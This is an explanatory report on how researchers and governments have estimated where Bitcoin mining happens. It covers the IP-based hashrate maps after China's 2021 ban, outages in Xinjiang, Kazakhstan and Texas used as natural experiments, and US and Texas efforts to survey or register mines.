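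The Chinese government announced its crackdown in May 2021 and enforced it in June. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on how decentralised blockchains are, says Bitcoin's hashrate fell from 197 to 68 EH/s in a month. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June. Comparing the best day with the worst exaggerates the fall, since the number of blocks in a day depends partly on luck. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) uses a figure of 51% for the drop in total hashrate caused by the ban, and notes that this is close to China's share on the map, which it gives as at most 44% in the months around the ban.

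A fall of that size suggests that nearly every miner in China switched off for a few weeks. The same paper also takes the match as a sign that pools weren't helping Chinese miners to hide. But a miner can mislead a pool without the pool's help, and a match in June is weak evidence of who was mining in August.

In October 2021 Cambridge published figures showing that China's share of Bitcoin's hashrate was zero in July and August, while by August the United States had 35.4% and Kazakhstan 18.1%. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported the figures and warned that covert mining was very possibly continuing in China. The hashrate that appeared to come from Ireland and Germany had recently risen, which the Cambridge researchers attributed to misleading addresses. People remembered the zero better than the warning, and four years later Reuters still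 reported, in *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, that China's share had slumped to zero after the ban.

### How much stopped, moved or hid

Cambridge's next figures, released in May 2022, put China's share of the world's hashrate at 22.29% (30.47 EH/s) in September 2021, up from zero in August. The researchers didn't believe that anyone could have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, then became confident enough to let their Chinese addresses show.

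The total hashrate supports this explanation. Dividing a country's hashrate by its share gives the size of the whole network, and subtracting China's part leaves what pools recorded everywhere else:

| Month | Whole network | Recorded in China | Recorded elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 121 EH/s | 0 EH/s | 121 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 137 EH/s | 30 EH/s | 106 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 188 EH/s | 40 EH/s | 148 EH/s |

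Between August and September, the hashrate recorded outside China fell by about 14 EH/s. Miners abroad were installing machines as fast as they could at the time, so they are unlikely to have switched off that much capacity. More likely, at least 14 EH/s had been in China all along and only its apparent location changed. If none of the 30 EH/s was newly switched on in September, about a quarter of the whole network was hidden in China in August.

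The amount of mining that left China is harder to estimate. China had 46% of the network in April, which was at most about 90 EH/s, based on the network's highest daily hashrate of 197 EH/s before the ban. By January 2022, it had 21.1% of a 188 EH/s network, or about 40 EH/s. Up to 50 EH/s had therefore moved abroad or gone out of use. The United States gained about 45 EH/s between June 2021 and January 2022, when its share reached 37.8%, but the map doesn't show how much of that gain came from machines shipped from China and how much from new ones.

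### The search inside China

Cambridge had to ask pools for their records, but Chinese officials could start with the internet providers. The main pools' addresses were publicly known, so a provider could identify the customers who connected to them. The Block's *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) describes a photograph, circulated among miners that October, of what looked like a government list from Shanghai. Each line gave a miner's address, the address of the pool it was connected to and the currency it was probably mining. Some small miners said that their provider had phoned to ask about suspected mining and then sent staff to look. Investigators could then check a miner's account with the electricity company, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021).

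Two rich provinces on the east coast, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, published what they found.

Jiangsu's communications administration counted 4,502 addresses involved in mining. Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, a January 2022 Chinese article on the crackdown, gives the administration's figures for traffic to mining pools (about 137 megabits a second) and the miners' electricity use (260,000 kilowatt-hours a day). The average per address was 30 kilobits a second and 2.4 kilowatts, which is less power than one modern Bitcoin ASIC needs. The miners used 0.01% of the province's electricity in total. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions.

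The Block adds that these miners had a combined hashrate of just over 10,000 TH/s. That is too low to match the electricity figure if they were all mining bitcoin. Even old ASICs that needed 100 J/TH would have drawn only about 1 megawatt at that hashrate, while 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day averages nearly 11 megawatts. Either the administration's estimates were very rough, or most of the electricity went to mining other currencies. The visible part of the Shanghai list was mostly ether, Ethereum's currency.

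Zhejiang screened 4,699 addresses and traced 184 of them to 77 public bodies, according to CoinDesk (2021). Forkast, citing the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission, gives 183 addresses and 78 bodies. It reports that in September four teams inspected 20 of the organisations, which they had not chosen on suspicion, and found that 14 had been mining on purpose. Across the whole group, 34 organisations had mined deliberately and 32 against their will, which suggests that someone had hijacked their computers. An address that correctly identified a mining site was therefore nearly as likely to lead to an unwilling organisation as to a deliberate miner.

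Officials found larger sites mainly through their electricity supply. Huanqiu reports that in the first nine months of 2021 Inner Mongolia closed 45 mining projects, in theory saving 6.58 TWh a year. That is an average of 750 megawatts, about 70 times what the 4,502 addresses in Jiangsu were using. Yunnan's energy bureau said in December that it had ended all direct power sales from small hydroelectric stations to miners and would save another 2 TWh a year. Inspectors there had to check the power stations as well as the customers' meters.

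In September 2021, eleven national agencies set out how to divide the work of finding miners. Electricity regulators were to look for abnormal consumption, telecoms regulators for traffic to mining pools, and banks for unusual payments. Market regulators were to check business registrations. The agencies also ordered a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan, or about 5 US cents, on each kilowatt-hour used for mining. Hainan province set its surcharge at 0.80 yuan.

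These surcharges alone were probably too low to stop anyone. Mathis puts the price of bitcoin in mid-October 2021 at around $54,650. At that price and a network hashrate of about 150 EH/s, a machine that needed 34 J/TH earned roughly 40 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used. Paying 5 or even 12 cents extra would have left a good profit. A utility also can't add a surcharge to a miner's bill until it knows who the miner is, and by then it can cut off the supply.

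The authorities paid particular attention to public bodies. At a video meeting on 10 November 2021, the state planning agency told provinces to monitor mining and punish it severely in state-owned machine rooms, according to *虚拟货币“挖矿”活动防治指南*, Guangdong Higher Education Society's guide for universities on preventing mining. The Edge Singapore's *China intensifies hunt for cryptocurrency miners in hiding* reported inspections at colleges in several provinces and worries about power supplies for the coming winter.

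The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), a notice to commercial data centre operators, told them to search their own premises, including customers' machines, and to sign by 25 June a promise not to mine. Operators that broke the promise would face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. This shifted much of the searching to the operators, but their promises are weak evidence if nobody checks them.

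According to Huanqiu, China had closed practically all its large mines by the end of 2021. Cambridge's figures for January 2022 still imply about 40 EH/s. At 40.6 J/TH, the average that miners reported for June 2022, this would need about 1.6 gigawatts, or 150 times what Jiangsu found, though mainland China has only 31 provinces and equivalent regions. Cambridge's sample was still skewed towards pools that had started in China and may have exaggerated the country's share, but hardly by enough to explain so large a gap. Miners in other provinces must have been running much more equipment than sweeps like Jiangsu's found, some of it probably at large sites.

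### China's share since 2022

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's mining map ends in January 2022, and its data on Chinese provinces end in June 2021. To estimate Bitcoin's carbon emissions, the Centre assumed that the geography of mining had not changed since the last map and that the remaining mining in China was spread evenly across the country. Miners' seasonal moves between Sichuan and Xinjiang show how inaccurate these assumptions could be.

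The most regular estimates since then come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the estimates combine data from pools with data on trade in ASICs and the use of different firmware, the software that runs on the machines. This method depends less on IP addresses, since somebody has to sell and deliver the hardware regardless of where it appears to be online.

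Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimated China's share of global hashrate at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025. The data company CryptoQuant told Reuters in November 2025 that the share was between 15% and 20%. Reuters also reported that Canaan, which may legally sell its mining machines in China, earned 2.8% of its revenue there in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A person familiar with the figures said that China's share of Canaan's revenue passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Buyers in China can still send machines abroad, and Canaan said that tariff uncertainty had hurt its American sales, which alone would raise China's share of its revenue. But the increase is large and agrees with the other estimates.

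Much of the new mining seems to be in Xinjiang, which has more electricity than it can send to other provinces. A miner there who gave only the surname Wang told Reuters that new projects were under construction. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that people in the hardware trade described brokers shipping large batches of machines to the region throughout 2025. It adds that public data do not break down mining by region within China, so Xinjiang's share is known only from hearsay.

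By mid-2026 China's share of the world's hashrate had fallen to 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, which was still the third largest after the United States and Russia. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributes the decline to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. The data give this some support, because China's hashrate had fallen by about 21% since late 2025, compared with 9% for the whole network. In the latest quarter, though, China's hashrate fell by 4% and the network's by 6.3%, and Philpot attributes the network's decline mainly to the low price of bitcoin. Assuming an average of 20 J/TH, the machines in China were still drawing about 2.3 gigawatts five years after the ban.

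### When addresses are good evidence

An investigator who wants to find people by their IP addresses needs access to a point that their connections pass through. Cambridge relied on records volunteered by a few mining pools, and could extrapolate from them only if those pools' members were typical of miners in general. Chinese officials needed a list of pools and the cooperation of internet providers. The providers' cooperation was easy to get because the state owns the big ones.

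The count also depends on miners having little reason to hide, and a ban gives them one. Cambridge's data were least reliable in the two months after the crackdown, when officials would most have wanted to know whether it had worked. After the ban, F2Pool, a large mining pool, stopped accepting customers who connected from inside China, so miners there had reason to hide their location from the pool as well as the police.

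A public total at least lets a researcher notice when IP addresses give the wrong locations. Bitcoin's total hashrate didn't show where the missing miners were, but it made their sudden return in September 2021 hard to believe. Someone has to visit to check a single site, as the Zhejiang inspectors did. A power cut can serve as a check on a whole region, because machines that lose electricity stop mining no matter which IP address they use.

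## Power cuts that showed where miners were

When a whole region loses its electricity or its internet connection, the mining machines there drop out together, and the fall in Bitcoin's hashrate gives an estimate of how much mining the region had. If every miner there stops and nobody else changes anything, the region's share is

share = 1 − (hashrate during the cut / hashrate before it)

A fall from 200 to 170 EH/s, for example, would put the region's share at 15%.

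The estimate is too low if some miners in the region keep running on generators or backup satellite or mobile links. It is too high if miners elsewhere switch off at the same time, perhaps because the price of bitcoin has dropped.

### How long a cut has to last

With fewer machines running, blocks arrive more slowly, but a short cut doesn't produce enough of them for a precise estimate. Suppose a region has 20% of the network, and a researcher compares the cut with one normal week before it:

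| Length of cut | Blocks expected | Typical error in the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 14 | 21 percentage points |
| 1 day | 115 | 8 percentage points |
| 1 week | 806 | 4 percentage points |

Mining pools can measure a fall in hashrate much faster, because they count their members' near misses as well as winning blocks. Many pools publish their hashrates, and anyone can add these up, though the total is only as accurate as the pools' reporting. CoinDesk's *How Accidents in Chinese Coal Mines Are Affecting Bitcoin Mining* (2021) gives such a total for 16 April 2021, when miners in Xinjiang were losing power. The pools reported about 128 EH/s, compared with a seven-day average of 165 EH/s for the whole network.

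### Xinjiang, April 2021

On 10 April 2021 a coal mine flooded in Hutubi County, in northern Xinjiang, and trapped 21 people. Five days later the local government announced safety inspections, which temporarily closed several power plants. Miners began losing electricity on 16 April, and power began to return about a week later.

In *Bitcoin blackout*, Scharnowski and Shi (2026) estimated the hashrate in three-hour windows and averaged the results. The average was about 170 EH/s in each of the two weeks before the cut and 130 EH/s from 16 to 22 April, a drop of 24%. The following week's average was not significantly different from that of the week before the cut, so the machines seem to have come back online.

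Cambridge's map gave Xinjiang about 25% of the world's mining at the time. That is very close, given that a one-week block count has an error of about four percentage points. The comparison assumes every miner in Xinjiang stopped. If only 80% did, the region's real share was 30%.

As a further check, Scharnowski and Shi converted the missing 40 EH/s into electricity. At 50 J/TH, the machines would have drawn 2,000 megawatts, which one large coal plant or several smaller ones could supply. They also found that Ethereum's hashrate hardly changed during the cut. Its miners were presumably somewhere else, so the result for Bitcoin can't be applied to other currencies.

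The choice of average also affects the estimated fall in block production. Scharnowski and Shi report that blocks took 16.37 minutes on average during the cut, compared with 11.72 minutes in a normal week earlier in April, which is a 28% fall in the rate of production. They seem to have averaged over hours, so an hour with one slow block counts as much as an hour with eight quick ones. Comparing their 16.37 minutes with the usual ten-minute pace would therefore overstate the fall, at nearly 40%.

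Early reports varied more. Tully (2021), in *How much Bitcoin comes from dirty coal?*, wrote that the blackout had stopped at least a third of all Bitcoin mining. The Block, in *Bitcoin's hash rate set to regain loss*, reported that the three-day average hash rate had fallen 16% and the seven-day average about 20%. An average taken early in a blackout may still include days before it began.

The Block also quoted Mustafa Yilham, of the mining firm Bixin, who used the same event to estimate China's share of the network. Yilham assumed that 80% of Chinese mining was in Xinjiang and that 80% of that had shut down. A fall of 20% to 25% then implied that China had at most 32% to 40% of the network, less than the 46% on Cambridge's map. But the map implies that Xinjiang had only about 54% of Chinese mining. If that is right and every miner in Xinjiang was off, the 24% fall implies that China had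 44% of the network. The blackout was good evidence about Xinjiang, but any figure for the rest of China depended on a guess about how much mining was there.

### The machines arrive in Kazakhstan

When China banned mining a few weeks later, many owners sent their machines across the border to Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) describes three months of fieldwork there. The head of sales at one large mining company recalled taking dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners looking for space. A student at a party in an Almaty flat found two of the three bedrooms full of running machines. TechSpot's *Bitcoin's global hashrate tumbles after Kazakhstan shuts off country's internet* gives an estimate of 87,849 machines moved from China.

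The miners' arrival showed up in Kazakhstan's electricity figures. Consumption had been growing by about 2% a year, but in 2021 it grew by 6.1%, and by 12% in the south, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Amendments in the field of electric power industry, construction of generating plants* (2022). If it had grown by 2%, the country would have used about 4.4 TWh less, an average of 500 megawatts. Since most of the machines came in the second half of the year, the extra load by December was probably well above that average. Some of the growth may have been recovery from the pandemic.

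Officials disagreed about how much mining was unregistered. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021) reports that the energy minister put registered mining at 600 megawatts and unregistered mining at 340. The deputy minister, Murat Zhurebekov, thought unregistered mining might be 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts. In The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry* (2021), however, Zhurebekov gives the same range for the abnormal growth in demand, and QazaqGreen (2022) seems to use it for all mining farms, half of them unregistered.

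Cambridge's map put Kazakhstan's share of the network at 18.1% in August 2021, or about 22 EH/s. Machines using 40 to 50 J/TH would need roughly 900 to 1,100 megawatts to produce that, excluding cooling. This is close to the minister's total of 940 megawatts and leaves little room for another 1,000 megawatts of unregistered mining on top of the registered 600.

### Kazakhstan loses its internet, January 2022

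Kazakhstan's government cut off the internet on 5 January 2022, during violent protests over fuel prices. The Internet Society's *National shutdown* dates the cutoff from 11:00 UTC that day to 10 January.

Tully (2022), in *Kazakhstan internet shutdown sheds light on a big Bitcoin mining mystery*, reports that 12% of Bitcoin's hashrate disappeared within a few hours. bne IntelliNews' *Internet blackouts amid Kazakhstan crisis ‘knock 13.4% off Bitcoin hashrate’* (2022) reports that the network's hashrate had fallen from 205 to 177 EH/s by the next day. BusinessLIVE's *Kazakhstan crackdown has outsize effect on bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that hashrate at the major pools fell by about 14%. Block times alone were not enough to measure a 12% fall in a few hours, but several large pools popular with Kazakh miners reported similar drops at the same moment.

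Alex de Vries of Digiconomist told Tully that Kazakhstan must have at least 12% of Bitcoin mining and probably a lot more, perhaps close to the 18% on Cambridge's map. He had good reason to treat the fall in mining as a minimum for the country's share, because some internet access remained during the shutdown. ForkLog (2022) reports that some wired and mobile providers stayed online. Cloudflare (2022), whose network carries a large amount of internet traffic, saw connections return briefly three times, around the president's public announcements, so an average over several days would have mixed hours with and without internet access.

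But the 18% figure also dated from August, and the network had grown a great deal by January. If Kazakhstan had kept the same 22 EH/s, its share in January would have been only about 11%. The shutdown removed about 28 EH/s, so mining there had probably grown since August, even though the government was already trying to limit it.

Bitcoin's price also fell by 6% to 9% during the shutdown, but this probably led few miners elsewhere to switch off. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the fall would have lowered the profitability threshold from about 170 to 156 J/TH, and hardly anyone was still running machines that inefficient.

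### Rationing and raids

Kazakhstan's government first tried to limit how much power miners could take from the grid. In September 2021 the energy minister proposed caps of 1 megawatt per farm and 100 megawatts for the whole industry, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan to restrict crypto miners amid power shortages*. The miners' association replied that the government should go after illegal miners instead. *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021) reports that by November, shortages in the south had led the mining firm Xive to close its farm there. A surcharge of 1 tenge (about a quarter of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour took effect on 1 January 2022.

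QazaqGreen reports that the grid operator, KEGOC, then cancelled all planned supply to miners from 24 to 31 January. On 25 January, a fault at a power station in Uzbekistan caused a blackout that spread to southern Kazakhstan. Estecahandy sees the blackout as the culmination of months of overconsumption. The blackout was a poor test of where the registered miners were, because they were already supposed to be off.

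Registration made miners easier to find, sometimes to their disadvantage. Estecahandy interviewed a woman who had declared her small farms in 2021 to pay the required taxes. Staff from the electricity company soon arrived with police and told her to stop mining. One of the policemen laughed and said they had found her because she had declared the farms. She knew of undeclared farms that kept running.

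In February 2022 the president ordered a search for illegal miners. In three days, teams from the energy ministry and the police shut down 34 sites with a combined capacity of 202 megawatts, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. By mid-March 106 farms had closed, 55 of them voluntarily. CoinDesk reports that the authorities also seized 67,000 machines and opened 25 criminal cases. At 3 kilowatts each, those machines would have drawn about 200 megawatts, well over half of the minister's estimate for unregistered mining but less than a fifth of the deputy minister's highest figure.

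Some of the miners had disguised their electricity use as that of other businesses. Two greenhouse companies were selling them spare power, and a mining farm near Taraz paid a preferential tariff meant for clothing production. The farm's managers had allegedly bribed employees of the grid company and the local supplier. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* describes a later case in which power companies supplied miners for two years with electricity intended for households. Officials can't rely on a utility's records if its staff are involved in the scheme.

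### Winter storms in Texas

Texas has had several sharp falls in mining during bad weather, but they are much harder to interpret. Bitcoin's hashrate dropped by about 100 EH/s, or 40%, between 21 and 24 December 2022 as a storm crossed North America, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Powered Off as Winter Storm Battered North America* (2022). The Block's *Bitcoin mining hash rate plunges more than 30%*, which used data from Coin Metrics, reported a fall from 230 to 155 EH/s. On Cambridge's last map, the United States had 37.8% of the network, so a 40% fall would have required every American miner and some miners elsewhere to switch off.

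In January 2024, The Block reported a 25% fall in Bitcoin's hashrate during another cold spell. According to Bitcoin News' *Texas Cold Snap*, the mining pool Foundry reported that 28.5% of its US hashrate was in Texas. If that share was typical of American miners, and the United States still had about 38% of the network, Texas had about 11% of the world's mining. Even a complete shutdown there would explain less than half of the fall.

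One problem is that the storms extended beyond Texas. Another is that many Texas miners switch off voluntarily. Some have fixed-price power contracts and can sell their electricity back to the grid when prices surge, while others stop when power costs more than they can earn. According to DL News, Texas miners voluntarily halted 99% of their activity in the December 2022 storm.

Majumder (2026) studied this in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, using hourly consumption data from three zones of the Texas grid in 2021 and 2022. Miners mostly kept running while power was cheap and began to switch off above a certain price. Above that price, a 10% rise in the power price reduced their consumption by about 3% when mining revenue was at its median, but made almost no difference when revenue was in the top quarter. The same storm would therefore produce a smaller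 fall when mining revenue was high, even if Texas had the same number of machines.

*Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025) describes a March 2025 forecast by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. ERCOT assumed that miners would cut their consumption to about 5% of the maximum once power cost more than $80.26 per megawatt-hour.

Headline figures for lost hashrate can be misleading, and estimates for the January 2026 winter storm range from about 11% to more than 40%. Gizmodo's *How Winter Storm Fern Slowed Down the Bitcoin Network* (2026) reports a fall from just over 1,000 EH/s on Friday to 687 EH/s on Sunday, or about 31%. FXStreet's *Bitcoin hashrate briefly drops to mid-2025 levels amid US winter storm* (2026) reports a fall of more than 40%, based on a different tracker. Gizmodo also quotes an observer who put the average block time at 12 minutes, which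 implies a fall of about 17%. Crypto News' *Massive US Storm Forces Bitcoin Miners Offline* (2026) cites a count of just over 110 EH/s offline, or about 11%. The larger figures are probably due partly to chance, because they are based on blocks from a single bad day.

ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) records no systemwide outages in Texas and no appeal to save electricity. The mining pool Luxor told Gizmodo that its users had cut their power consumption by about half because electricity prices were high across the major US grids.

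Production figures for individual companies were more informative. AMBCrypto's *US Bitcoin miners cut output during Winter Storm Fern* reports that daily output fell from about 16 bitcoin to 3 at Riot Platforms, which has a large site in Texas, and from 22 to 12 at CleanSpark. Such figures exist only for companies whose mining income analysts can already identify.

### What an outage has to be like

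Estimating a region's mining from an outage requires a public, continuous measure of the whole network's output. The outage must also be confined to that region and unavoidable for miners there. Xinjiang came closest to meeting these conditions. In Kazakhstan, the borders of the shutdown were clear, but some connections kept working. The Texas storms affected many states at once, and miners chose whether to stop.

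The region also has to contain a large share of the network's mining. A government could deliberately cut power to a district to see how much mining was there, using block times to estimate the fall in hashrate. For a week-long cut to produce a fall of twice the typical error, the district would need about 8% of the network's hashrate. At the hashrate of November 2026 and 20 J/TH, that is roughly 1.6 gigawatts of mining machines.

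## How the United States tried to count its mining sites

Most American miners operate legally, so the government could in principle ask them how much electricity they use. After China's ban, the United States had more mining than any other country, and members of Congress pressed the Department of Energy to make miners disclose their energy use and emissions. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the department's statistical agency, took on the work. It already collects data from manufacturers and the owners of commercial buildings.

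### Two estimates from public information

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (1 February 2024) gives two estimates that the agency made before sending out any survey.

EIA made one estimate from the top down. It multiplied Cambridge's range for Bitcoin's electricity use in 2023, 67 to 240 TWh, by 38%, the US share on Cambridge's mining map. The result was 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity demand.

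The 38% share dated from January 2022. It had been 3.4% in January 2020, so EIA had little reason to think it would stay the same for two more years. But an error in the share matters less than the width of Cambridge's range. At Cambridge's central estimate of 120 TWh, a 38% share is 46 TWh. Shares of 30% and 45% would be 36 and 54 TWh, both well inside EIA's published range.

The other estimate works from the bottom up:

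1. EIA's staff looked for mining sites in company financial reports, the trade press, news articles and internet searches. They also used letters that mining companies had sent to members of Congress in the autumn of 2022. They found 137 sites.
2. For 101 of these, they found a figure for the most power the site could draw. The figures added up to 10,275 MW.
3. They supposed that the sites ran at 80% of capacity on average, based on information from a few mines.
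4. That gave about 70 TWh a year.

EIA remarked that 70 TWh was close to the high end of its top-down range. The two estimates agree better than that suggests, because the range is for all of 2023 and the list of sites is from early 2024, when the network was larger. Cambridge's best guess for January 2024 was 19.0 GW, and a 38% share of that is 7.2 GW, or about 63 TWh a year. The list of sites and Cambridge's map come from almost entirely different data, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that both are roughly right.

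Luck may have helped, though. Each ten percentage points of utilisation changes the total by 9 TWh, and EIA said that it lacked the data for a well-sourced utilisation figure. The total also leaves out the 36 sites whose capacity EIA didn't know. If they were as large as the others, they would add about 26 TWh, though they were probably smaller, since companies and journalists pay more attention to big sites. The total could also be too high, because a company's stated capacity may be what it hopes to use one day. Figures vary even for famous sites. EIA listed two neighbouring mines in Rockdale, Texas, at up to 500 MW each, while RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Begins Registering Crypto Mining Facilities* later put Riot's mine there at 700 MW.

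### Why miners were hard to pick out

A statistical agency usually starts with a list of everyone it wants to measure, then surveys all of them or a representative sample. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) had no such list for cryptocurrency miners, who range from a person with one workstation to a company with 100,000 machines and are scattered among millions of electricity customers. Miners can also relocate, because their machines are often stacked in shipping containers that can be trucked to wherever power is cheaper. When EIA did identify a mine, data on its power use was often unavailable or unclear.

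One set of the agency's records did show mining directly. Owners of nearly every US power plant report how much electricity the plant generates, and some miners had set up at power plants. EIA looked at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania that had been running well below capacity. Their combined output rose sharply from 2021, when the miners arrived, and the plants used a growing share of it on site instead of sending it to the grid.

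But EIA already knew about these miners from press articles and company reports. It couldn't have identified them from the records alone, because a new factory next to a power plant could produce the same pattern. A mine that buys its electricity from the grid doesn't appear in the records.

### The 34 largest mines

Academic researchers have also studied individual mines. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *The Environmental Burden of the United States' Bitcoin Mining Boom*, located the 34 largest US mines in 2022 and identified the power plants that increased their output to supply them. They wanted to know who was breathing the extra pollution, which can't be determined from a national total.

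From mid-2022 to mid-2023, the 34 mines used 32.3 TWh of electricity, a third more than the city of Los Angeles, and averaged about 108 MW each. Fossil fuels generated 85% of that electricity. Multiplying Cambridge's estimates for those months by the same 38% gives about 40 TWh for all US mining, of which the 34 mines would account for roughly four fifths.

This concentration helps explain how EIA could get a plausible total from press clippings and company reports. A list of the few dozen biggest mines covers most of the electricity use, even if it omits hundreds of small ones.

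### A survey that lasted a month

EIA wanted figures from the miners themselves. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed survey and take comments before the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can approve it. EIA used the faster process for emergencies.

EIA administrator Joseph DeCarolis argued in *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities*, a letter to OMB dated 24 January 2024, that public harm was reasonably likely if the agency waited to survey miners. The price of bitcoin had risen about 50% in three months, which would encourage more mining, and a cold snap was already straining the grid in the central United States. DeCarolis pointed to Plattsburgh, New York, where mining had affected electricity prices in 2018. Other federal departments had no authoritative data either. EIA planned to send a form to 82 mining companies every month for six months,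 and estimated that each response would take half an hour.

The emergency argument had weak points. DeCarolis wrote that EIA could not quantify the likelihood of harm, and gave this as a reason for urgency. The agency also planned to publish its findings in the second half of 2024, long after the cold snap would have ended.

OMB approved the survey in two days. Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February, the day before the first answers were due. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) quotes their complaint about "contrived and self-inflicted urgency". They said the survey would harm them because they couldn't recover the cost of complying, they risked prosecution if they refused, and the form asked for commercially sensitive information.

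EIA replied that it would not punish anyone for failing to answer before 25 March and would not share any data until then. Its lawyers added that the form would take half an hour, which they called a trivial burden, but the miners said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it.

*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas on 23 February, stopped EIA from collecting data for 14 days. The judge called the half-hour estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading" and thought the miners were likely to show that EIA's facts fell far short of justifying an emergency.

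Three days later the agency gave up the emergency survey in favor of the ordinary procedure. EIA explained in a letter to OMB, attached to *Supplemental Declaration by Joseph DeCarolis* (DeCarolis, 2024), that because of the lawsuit it could no longer collect any data before the end of the winter.

The two sides then settled and filed their terms on 1 March in *Notice of Agreement* (2024). EIA agreed to destroy everything miners had sent in and anything that arrived later. The government paid $2,199.45 towards the miners' costs and admitted no wrongdoing. EIA also agreed to replace its 9 February proposal for a regular three-year survey and to restart the comment period. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension; Withdrawal* (2024) formally cancelled the original proposal a week after the filing.

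No court decided whether the survey was lawful. The miners' strongest argument was about procedure. Under the agreement, EIA could still propose another survey, and miners could challenge it.

Even a successful survey would have missed miners outside the 82 companies, because EIA could send the form only to companies it already knew about. The survey would have replaced the guess of 80% utilisation with real figures, and probably added sites that those companies had never publicised.

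Later in 2024, EIA held an online session to explain how it would develop a new survey. Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage* reports that miners now asked EIA to cover all data centres. An executive at the mining company Marathon Digital said the industry would be sceptical of a survey that left out traditional data centres. Lee Bratcher, head of the Texas Blockchain Council, suggested a broader survey could distinguish mines, which can switch off when power is short, from data centres that never fully shut down. Margot Paez, a researcher at Georgia Tech, thought companies might be more comfortable giving their data to academics than to the government.

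### Registration in Texas

Texas has the country's highest concentration of Bitcoin mines. In 2023, its legislature passed *S.B. No. 1929*, which requires the largest ones to register. The Public Utility Commission of Texas set out the details in its *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, which it signed in November 2024.

A mine on the main Texas grid must register if it needs more than 75 MW in total and its operator could choose to switch off at least 10% of its peak demand, for example when prices are high. Existing mines had until 1 February 2025. The operator must give the site's address and meter number, the landlord's name, the peak load it expects in each of the next five years, and its actual peak and total consumption in the previous year. It must also say whether the buildings can be moved. An authorised person must swear that the information is correct, and the operator must renew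 the registration by 1 March every year.

The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the commission can fine miners up to $25,000 a day for failing to register. Miners had asked for a lower class of violation, with a limit of $1,000. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 75 MW mine spends about $90,000 a day on electricity, so the lower fine would have been a minor expense. The fine is the commission's only means of enforcement, and an unregistered mine may still operate.

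The mining company MARA, formerly Marathon Digital, objected to most of the rule. It argued that the commission was asking for more than the law allowed and that much of the information would be of little use. The commission answered that it had previously known about only some of the large mines and could lose track of them when they changed owners.

The commission also turned down two suggestions that would have made the register more complete, so it relies on miners to come forward. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted it to encourage smaller mines to register, but the commission said the law covered only larger ones. A group of industrial electricity users wanted power retailers to tell every customer above 50 MW about the rule. The commission said customers that large could be expected to keep up with the law themselves.

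The 75 MW threshold probably leaves out many mines. EIA found that individual sites can have 10,000 to 20,000 machines. At 3 kilowatts each, those machines would draw only 30 to 60 MW.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well registration has worked, because the public can't see the entries in the commission's online portal, and the commission doesn't seem to have published how many mines have registered or how much power they use. The commission shares the information with ERCOT, the grid operator, which needs it to plan for demand.

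The company Satoshi Energy asked what would happen to a mine that switched to other work. The commission saw no need for a special procedure because the operator "may allow its registration as a virtual currency mining facility to lapse". If a mine stopped mining in April 2025 and its operator did nothing, the registration would run out on 1 March 2026. Commission staff would have until the end of 2026 to list it as unrenewed, and until 31 January 2027 to send the list to ERCOT. The list would not have to show whether the operator had closed the site, changed its business or forgotten to renew.

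In practice ERCOT may find out sooner, because operators must report changes to their registered details within 30 days, including changes to the share of their load that they can switch off. But the rule doesn't require them to report what a site is used for after it stops mining.

### Mines that become AI data centres

That gap matters because many mining companies are now turning to AI. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 11 listed mining companies had committed about 2,700 MW to AI by the end of 2025. This equals about a quarter of the capacity EIA had found in the United States two years earlier, although a few of the companies' sites are in other countries. Capacity the companies had contracted but not yet switched on would roughly double the AI share.

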